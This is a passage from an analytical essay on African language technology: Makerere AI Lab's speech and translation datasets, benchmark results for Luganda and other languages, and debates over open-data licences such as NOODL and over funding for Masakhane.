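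The prompts had a practical benefit. All five languages have translations of the same English sentences, so someone could use the data to train a system that translates directly between Acholi and Lumasaba, a pair for which ready-made text must be very scarce. The loss is also smaller for Luganda than for the three smaller languages, because Luganda has ten times as many collected sentences as translated ones.

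A Kenyan project, also supported by the Lacuna Fund, took the opposite approach. Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues (2025), in *Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora*, had speakers of Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo write their own sentences or record conversations, and then translated the results into Swahili. They suggest that a foreign text, such as a Bible story, might still be useful for reminding someone of something else to write about. Makerere's prompts worked in much the same way, except that people responded to them in English.

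English text also marks a gender distinction that Luganda pronouns lack, so a system translating from Luganda into English often has to choose between "he" and "she". Wairagala and colleagues, including Nakatumba-Nabende, give the example of "Musawo mu ddwaliro ly'e Mulago", which is translated as "He is a doctor at Mulago Hospital" although the Luganda does not specify the doctor's gender. They counted the pronouns in their English text and found that "he", "his" and "him" were the most common.

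To measure the effect on translation, they wrote 1,000 English sentences with gendered words, had them translated into Luganda, and used them to test their model. From the model's output they built word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar ways end up close together. They then checked whether words for men and words for women were close to different topics, such as science or the arts. On one measure of bias, where zero means none, the score was 0.97 with one way of building the embeddings and 0.52 with another. These scores are bound to be unstable because they are based on only about 10,000 words of text. Wairagala and colleagues say that human evaluation confirmed the bias, and their example makes that easy to believe, but the study is weak evidence of how large the bias is.

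### Listening to the radio

Many Ugandans who rarely use the internet listen to the radio and phone in to talk shows. Mukiibi and colleagues, again including Nakatumba-Nabende, wanted software that could find what callers said about subjects such as COVID-19. The United Nations had already tried this in Uganda, and one of its systems, trained on nine hours of speech, got about half the words wrong.

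The lab recorded online streams from more than ten Luganda stations, every day from six in the morning to eleven at night, for at least three months. Luganda linguists transcribed the recordings, including slips and half-finished words. The recordings contain speech over telephone lines, music and people talking over each other, and the speech is much closer to ordinary conversation than the sentences on Common Voice.

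The radio data is also mostly male. In the part of the training data where listeners noted the speakers' gender, men spoke alone for 67.8 hours and women for 7.5. On Common Voice, where the lab could choose whom to recruit, women contributed slightly more than men. Radio includes people who would never visit a recording website, but the data also inherits any imbalance in who gets on air.

The published corpus has 155 hours of audio, but only 20 of them come with transcripts, because a station had agreed to release only that part of the transcribed audio. The paper mentions the station's permission but not the callers', so these speakers were sources of data more than participants. The licence forbids commercial use and altered versions. The paper calls the corpus publicly available, but according to the download page, Makerere AI Lab's *The Makerere Radio Speech Corpus* (2022), people must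 ask the lab for access so that it can monitor who uses the files.

### How much speech is enough?

In December 2025, Nakatumba-Nabende and seven Makerere colleagues published a larger test of speech recognition. Nahabwe, Kagumire and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages*, trained four existing models on 13 languages, starting with one hour of transcribed speech and going up to 400 hours where they had enough. They kept the test recordings for each language the same throughout. For two of the models, they also measured the effect of adding a language model. These are the error rates for Luganda:

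| Model | WER after 1 hour | After 50 hours | After 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R | 93.4% | 49.7% | 40.5% |
| XLS-R with language model | 83.6% | 29.1% | 17.4% |
| W2v-BERT | 55.7% | 44.3% | 39.8% |
| W2v-BERT with language model | 38.2% | 21.9% | 16.3% |
| Whisper | 98.9% | 30.1% | 20.5% |
| MMS | 59.0% | 48.5% | 42.7% |

W2v-BERT trained on 50 hours of speech with a language model does far better than W2v-BERT trained on 200 hours without one. If the language model had not seen the test sentences, this is a strong argument for collecting more text rather than recording more people when a team has to choose. But in Bemba, a Zambian language, adding a language model to XLS-R trained on 100 hours of speech raised the error rate from 42.5% to 58.5%, probably because the written text was too unlike the recorded conversations.

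Swahili reached 6.6% with 400 hours and a language model. Its best result without one was 11.4%.

The study's advice on which model to choose is less clear. The abstract recommends MMS and W2v-BERT for very small amounts of data, while the conclusion says that Whisper and MMS adapt quickly. The Luganda results support the abstract's advice, since Whisper got almost every word wrong with one hour of training data. Nahabwe and colleagues also left Kinyarwanda out of some tests because the models had originally been trained on Kinyarwanda recordings. They kept Luganda, although they report that the original training included a lot of Luganda too.

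They find that read speech is easier to recognize than conversation. All four models had a WER below 4% with 50 hours of read Afrikaans, but 28% or more with 100 hours of conversational Akan. Since these are different languages, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the style of speech.

### Pictures instead of prompts

Makerere also took part in WAXAL, a collection of speech in 27 African languages that Google organised with African universities and companies. Nakatumba-Nabende is one of five Makerere authors on the paper about it, *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026). According to the paper, Makerere collected everyday speech in five languages for speech recognition and studio recordings in four for synthetic voices. The collection ran from January 2021 to March 2024, overlapping with the five-language project.

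For the everyday speech, people described pictures in their own language. This avoided English sentences, but Google still influenced the subject matter, because some of the pictures came from its Open Images collection, according to Google's *WAXAL* announcement (Siyavora and Diack, 2026). The corpus has about 46 transcribed hours of Luganda. When Diack and colleagues tested MMS on Luganda picture descriptions, a version trained on other descriptions had a WER of 19%, and one trained on read sentences had 35%. On read sentences, the first had a WER of 46% and the second 39%. Each version did better on the kind of speech it was trained on, which is a good reason not to rely on read sentences alone. The gap on the descriptions may partly reflect the amount of training data, because the read collection has only about 12 hours per language.

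Diack and colleagues say that the African partners led the collection and kept full ownership of the data. They add that transcribers earned well above the local hourly average, but give no figure. The licence lets anyone use the data, including for profit, if they give credit. As an owner, Makerere gets recognition and can also offer the data under other terms, but it can't stop a company from using the data or ask for a share of the proceeds. The radio corpus gives the lab much more control but is harder for everyone else to use. WAXAL's owners are the partner institutions, not the thousands of people who described the pictures, so HapaKenya (2026), a Kenyan news site, goes too far in writing that the intellectual property stays with the people who created the data.

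When the WAXAL corpus came out, Nakatumba-Nabende said in a statement published by TechArena (2026) on 2 February 2026 that AI "must speak our languages and understand our contexts" to make a difference in Africa. She said WAXAL gave "our researchers" the data to build speech technologies that "reflect our unique communities". In HapaKenya's version, she also said that the project had strengthened research capacity in Uganda and supported new work by students and staff. A statement for a product launch was unlikely to be critical, but she talks about African researchers building the technology, not about the wider public that Nekoto and colleagues wanted to involve. Practical AI gave a broader description of her lab when she appeared on the podcast in October 2021, saying that it looks for problems that matter to African communities and works with the eventual users on solutions. Her most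 direct statement that native speakers should help to build the models as well as the data is in the 2024 paper, which she wrote with ten colleagues.

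## How was the work received?

Few people have written about Nakatumba-Nabende's own part in this work. Her seats on the UN's scientific panel and the Lacuna Fund's advisory panel suggest that institutions trust her judgement, though neither appointment is a review of her research. Most of the praise has gone to Masakhane, including an award for a paper that doesn't name her. The published criticism most closely connected to her is about the licence on a Makerere dataset, and it doesn't name her either.

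### An award for the method

In 2021 the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, set up a Research Award of the Year and made the 2020 paper by Nekoto and colleagues a joint winner. According to Stellenbosch University, the foundation said the paper and the community had fundamentally changed the approach to low-resourced languages in Africa. Because the award recognises potential impact, it is better evidence that the idea impressed people than that it had worked.

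Universities found it hard to describe a project without a leader. According to the University of Pretoria's *Congratulations to Dr Vukosi Marivate on his team's joint win* (2021), Marivate led the team, although the paper's author list begins with the symbol for the whole community. Stellenbosch wrote that the project was the first to do a human evaluation of a machine translation system, but others had done such evaluations decades earlier.

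In *Power to the People?*, Abeba Birhane and her co-authors are more cautious. They treat Masakhane's translation project as an attempt at bottom-up participation and discuss it in terms of empowerment, meaning participants' influence over the project and over the terms on which they take part. They write that the project "sought" to increase empowerment, which leaves open how far it succeeded.

### What other researchers did with the data

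Other researchers have responded to MasakhaNER mainly by using it. *HausaNLP* (Muhammad, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) cites it as recent community-driven work on Hausa. In 2023 Ruder and colleagues converted the dataset's labels into MasakhaNER-X, a form in which a model writes out the names it finds instead of labelling each word. This made it possible to test large language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

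Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues (2023) did so in *AfroBench* as part of a much larger test, which they have since revised. It covers 64 African languages, 15 tasks and 22 datasets. The NER part has 18,192 test items in 20 languages. They gave each large model written instructions in five different wordings and reported the best result. In a second round, they added five worked examples for three of the models. For comparison, they trained AfroXLMR, a much smaller model already adapted to African languages, on the labelled data for each task.

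| Model | NER, no examples (F1) | NER, five examples (F1) | Sentiment, no examples (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfroXLMR, trained on labelled data | 84.6 | – | 72.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 50.8 | 14.5 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.8 | 37.4 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 40.7 | 45.0 | 68.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.4 | – | 52.2 |
| Aya-101 | 0.0 | – | 63.4 |

The gap between prompted and trained models in AfroBench is largest for NER, where GPT-4o scored 44 points below the trained model. It came within about four points on sentiment, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative.

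Some of that gap probably comes from output format. Aya-101 could judge the sentiment of African-language text reasonably well, so its score of exactly zero on NER suggests that it did not write its answers in the required form. Gemma's score fell from 50.8 to 14.5 after it was given five correct examples, which also looks more like a formatting problem than a failure to recognise names. The trained model had also learned from thousands of sentences what Masakhane's annotators count as a name and where they think it ends. The result shows that labelled data was very useful for getting this particular output, but it is weaker evidence that the large models couldn't recognise a Luganda name.

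The scores are also old, since the large models in the table date from 2024 or earlier and their makers have replaced them several times. Ojo and colleagues later added GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 to a cheaper version of the benchmark, but that version leaves out NER. A high score from a newer model would also be hard to interpret, because the MasakhaNER test sentences are public and may be in its training data, which companies rarely disclose.

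*Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, built using data from both Makerere and Masakhane. The models are meant to cover the 40 or so languages spoken in Uganda. Sunbird started from Qwen 3, an existing open model, and trained it further on a large collection of text. The collection included Makerere's translation corpus and MAFAND-MT, Masakhane's collection of translated news, as well as Bible translations in 28 languages, out-of-print books and transcribed radio programmes. The larger model had the best translation scores in 24 of the 31 Ugandan languages tested. In one example, someone asks in Acholi how to apply for a passport. Sunflower's reply explains which office to go to, while ChatGPT's reply treats the question as one about a distance in kilometres.

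The translation scores can't be credited to Makerere or Masakhane in particular, because the project used so many sources. It does show that a local team found both datasets worth using. Akera and colleagues also make an argument very close to Masakhane's, that people who live in a region and speak its languages can spot a model's failures faster than a remote team with hired labellers.

Much of this reuse comes from people close to the original work. Five of AfroBench's seven authors list Masakhane as an affiliation, including Adelani, the lead author of both MasakhaNER papers. Muhammad and Marivate, who co-wrote the Hausa survey, also worked on the 2020 translation paper. Sunbird AI notes in its *SALT (Sunbird African Language Technology) Dataset* that it built its main dataset with Makerere's AI lab. Such overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but it makes the reuse less independent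 than it first appears.

### Unpaid work and open data

Masakhane's early work relied on volunteers, and critics have asked who benefits from what the volunteers made. Birhane and her co-authors expect large companies to profit from open datasets, and warn that these companies could also gain "control and legitimacy". A company could presumably gain legitimacy by using data made with a community to present its product as ethical, even if the community had no say in the product.

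Okorie and Marivate (2024), in *How African NLP Experts Are Navigating the Challenges of Copyright*, give the example of MakerereNLP, a Makerere project that released text and speech in languages of Uganda, Tanzania and Kenya under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone may use the data commercially if they give credit and share any adapted dataset on the same terms. A company could therefore build a product from donated voices and sell it to the people who donated them.

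Okorie and Marivate present this project as an example of Masakhane's work, but it appears to be the five-language project for which Nakatumba-Nabende was first author. They also call the voice contributions free, which is slightly too strong if it is the same project, since contributors got internet bundles and some won cash. Their main point still holds, because neither reward gave contributors a share in later products.

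Okorie and Marivate are sympathetic critics. Marivate co-founded Masakhane, and they both defend volunteering as what allowed groups without money to get started. They don't think stricter licences are an easy answer. A ban on commercial use is hard to enforce because it is difficult to tell what data went into a model, and requiring adapted datasets to stay open can put off companies that might otherwise invest in the language. They mention Ghana NLP as an example of how to pay for the work, since it charges for some tools and gives others away.

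Masakhane responded to the complaint about labour by paying its annotators in 2022. This dealt with the hours people worked but not with what happened to the data afterwards, which several groups have tried to address with new licences.

### Licences that treat users differently

Chijioke Okorie of the University of Pretoria and Melissa Omino of Strathmore University in Kenya designed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL). In *The NOODL license*, Omino worries that companies elsewhere will build tools from African data faster than Africans can, so that African developers "are relegated to data collectors".

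The NOODL licence sets terms according to where the user is. It treats a country as developing if the World Bank does not class it as high-income, according to Tarkowski (2026) in *An experiment in equitable data licensing*. A start-up in Kampala can use a NOODL dataset on much the same terms as an ordinary Creative Commons licence, while a company in California must first provide whatever benefit the dataset's makers ask for, such as money, computing power, training or a role in building the system. Users in developing countries must also keep the data within developing countries, according to a summary by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore.

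Advocates of open data objected that this restricts access to a shared resource. Omino replied that language communities do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". Tarkowski largely agrees with her. He argues that identical terms favour those who already have computers and capital, and that having to contact the dataset's makers is useful because it makes users deal with the community. Mozilla commissioned his report, and its data projects supported the licence's development, so the report is not fully independent.

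He still acknowledges the licence's weaknesses. It is unclear what a community could do if a company ignored the terms. The licence gives little guidance on what counts as a fair benefit. China is not a high-income country under the licence's definition, so a Chinese AI company gets the same easy terms as a student in Kampala.

Some dataset makers seem to misunderstand what the licence does. According to *Mafoko* and a 2026 paper on Setswana sentiment data, which both use NOODL, commercial users are the ones who have to negotiate. Tarkowski points out that the legal text has no general restriction on commercial use, and that the obligation depends on the user's country. On his reading, a university in Toronto owes something even for unpaid research, while a company in Shenzhen owes nothing. The licence may therefore not work as expected for dataset makers who want to charge companies and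 help researchers.

Uptake of the licence is small but slightly larger than Tarkowski suggests. In April 2026 he counted one dataset that used it, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language, whose contributors chose the licence in workshops. *Mafoko* (2025), a collection of South African terminology, had already adopted it. The radio recordings from northern Uganda in Mozilla Data Collective's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) had too, though these so far amount to about 350 clips, all in English. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the Setswana paper, adopted it in May.

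Other groups have written different rules. *The Esethu Framework* (2025) sets out a licence that lets anyone use isiXhosa data for research and lets African organisations use it commercially. Other companies must pay, and that income pays speakers to make more data. Lelapa AI, which Marivate co-founded, developed the licence after arguing that companies from anywhere outside Africa, including China, should pay. *GhanaNLP Parallel Corpora* (2026) describes a simpler approach that forbids military use and requires written permission for any commercial use, which is a barrier for Ghanaian start-ups too.

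*Swivuriso* (2025), a paper on a South African speech dataset, argues that announcing a standard open licence is no longer enough, and that dataset makers should explain how the community will benefit. But Okorie told Tarkowski that funders typically require makers to give up all rights in the data. She also found in a workshop that many people were using open licences without fully understanding them.

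### Whose tests, and which languages?

Another complaint is that African benchmarks often reuse tasks designed for English. MasakhaNER adapted its labels from an English dataset, and some of the newer tests in AfroBench are translations of English questions, such as a Yorùbá maths problem about someone called Ryan who plants two flowers a day. *Designing Language Technologies for Social Good* recommends a dialogue about goals, which is one remedy. Akera and colleagues also criticise standard multilingual benchmarks for favouring tasks like sentence classification over local needs such as healthcare consultations.

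The best reply is that a shared test can measure neglect. Ojo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same seven tasks in English and in 14 African languages. It averaged 85.1 in English and 66.0 in the African languages. A test written only around local needs could not have produced that comparison. The reply is less convincing as a guide to what people should build, because a model could do as well in African languages as in English on questions like the one about Ryan's flowers and still not help a nurse in Gulu.

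AfroBench covers only about 3% of Africa's living languages, and 60% of the languages it covers appear in fewer than five of its datasets. Models also tend to perform better in languages with more text online. Among the African languages in the smaller test, they did best in Swahili, which has over 2.4 gigabytes of text, and worst in Wolof, which has about five megabytes. Even for Hausa, which Muhammad and colleagues put at about 120 million first-language speakers, they find many tasks that researchers have barely studied.

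Sunflower is a partial answer, because Sunbird tried to cover a whole country's languages instead of adding the continent's biggest languages one at a time. Its team had to scan printed books and transcribe radio broadcasts, which is slow and needs funding.

### Are more Africans publishing?

African researchers have become more visible since Caines found almost none at the major conferences. Nekoto and colleagues reported that more than ten participants in the translation project had since published work on particular languages. By 2024, Okorie and Marivate put Masakhane's network at more than 2,000 African researchers. But these figures don't show how much of the imbalance remains, because they are head counts rather than the share Caines measured, and the conferences have also grown.

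Repeating Caines's count for the same conferences would be the fairest test, but one paper with 61 authors can change the total more than a dozen papers with few authors. Affiliations also don't show where people come from. Adelani, who is Nigerian, lists Canadian institutions in AfroBench, and Muhammad lists Imperial College London ahead of a university in Kano.

Masakhane probably deserves some of the credit for whatever growth there has been. Muhammad and colleagues describe recent work on Hausa as mostly community-driven, and the people who published after joining the translation project are direct evidence. How much credit it deserves is harder to say, because the Deep Learning Indaba was training African researchers before Masakhane existed, the Lacuna Fund began paying for datasets soon afterwards, and multilingual models made it much easier to work on a new language. Makerere's lab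 is about ten years older than Masakhane, so it is doubtful that its papers should count as Masakhane's success.

### The money in 2026

Masakhane once had no funds, but in September 2025 the Gates Foundation committed $4,998,785 over 40 months to the Masakhane Research Foundation for language models and tools, according to the Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025). The Gates Foundation's *Makerere University College of Computing and Information Sciences* (2024) records a much smaller grant to the college, $249,400 for a speech recognition benchmark and guidelines for African languages. That grant may well have paid for the comparison of models that Nakatumba-Nabende and her colleagues published in December 2025.

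Masakhane has also become a funder. Its African Languages Hub shortlisted 93 applicants from 22 countries in 2025 and chose four for grants, according to The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap*. The Hub's larger joint programme, LINGUA Africa, offers grants of $50,000 to $250,000, with up to $400,000 in cloud computing credits, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane launches LINGUA Africa to fund African language AI* (2026). Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that the programme received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, that 85% of the applications came from Africa, and that the Hub announced 26 winners at the Deep Learning Indaba in Lagos.

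The full list, in Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*, covers more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages. Many of the projects have a specific use, such as legal help for women in Malawi or advice for small farmers, which partly answers the complaint about benchmarks. A few are for languages that rarely appear in any dataset, including Tjwao and Doma. Five of the 26 winning organisations are based outside Africa, including the American company Crails, which will build a collection of medical speech in Luganda.

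The programme also makes the argument about open data more awkward. Its stated aim is to create open language resources, and Microsoft thanks Google.org and the Gates Foundation for helping to evaluate and select the projects. So two of the companies best placed to profit from open African data, Microsoft and Google (through its charitable arm), helped choose which data people will make. Siminyu worried in 2022 that someone would have to decide what to fund. Large American technology companies are now among those deciding, though the money also pays for work that volunteers could hardly have done alone.

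Makerere won support for one project, a speech dataset on maternal and child health in Luganda, Acholi, Dholuo, Dinka and Juba Arabic. The size of its award is not public. According to the Masakhane African Languages Hub's *Announcement successful applicants*, some winners receive cash and computing while others receive only computing. Microsoft's list names institutions and not the people in charge, so the award is evidence of Makerere's standing but not recognition of Nakatumba-Nabende herself.
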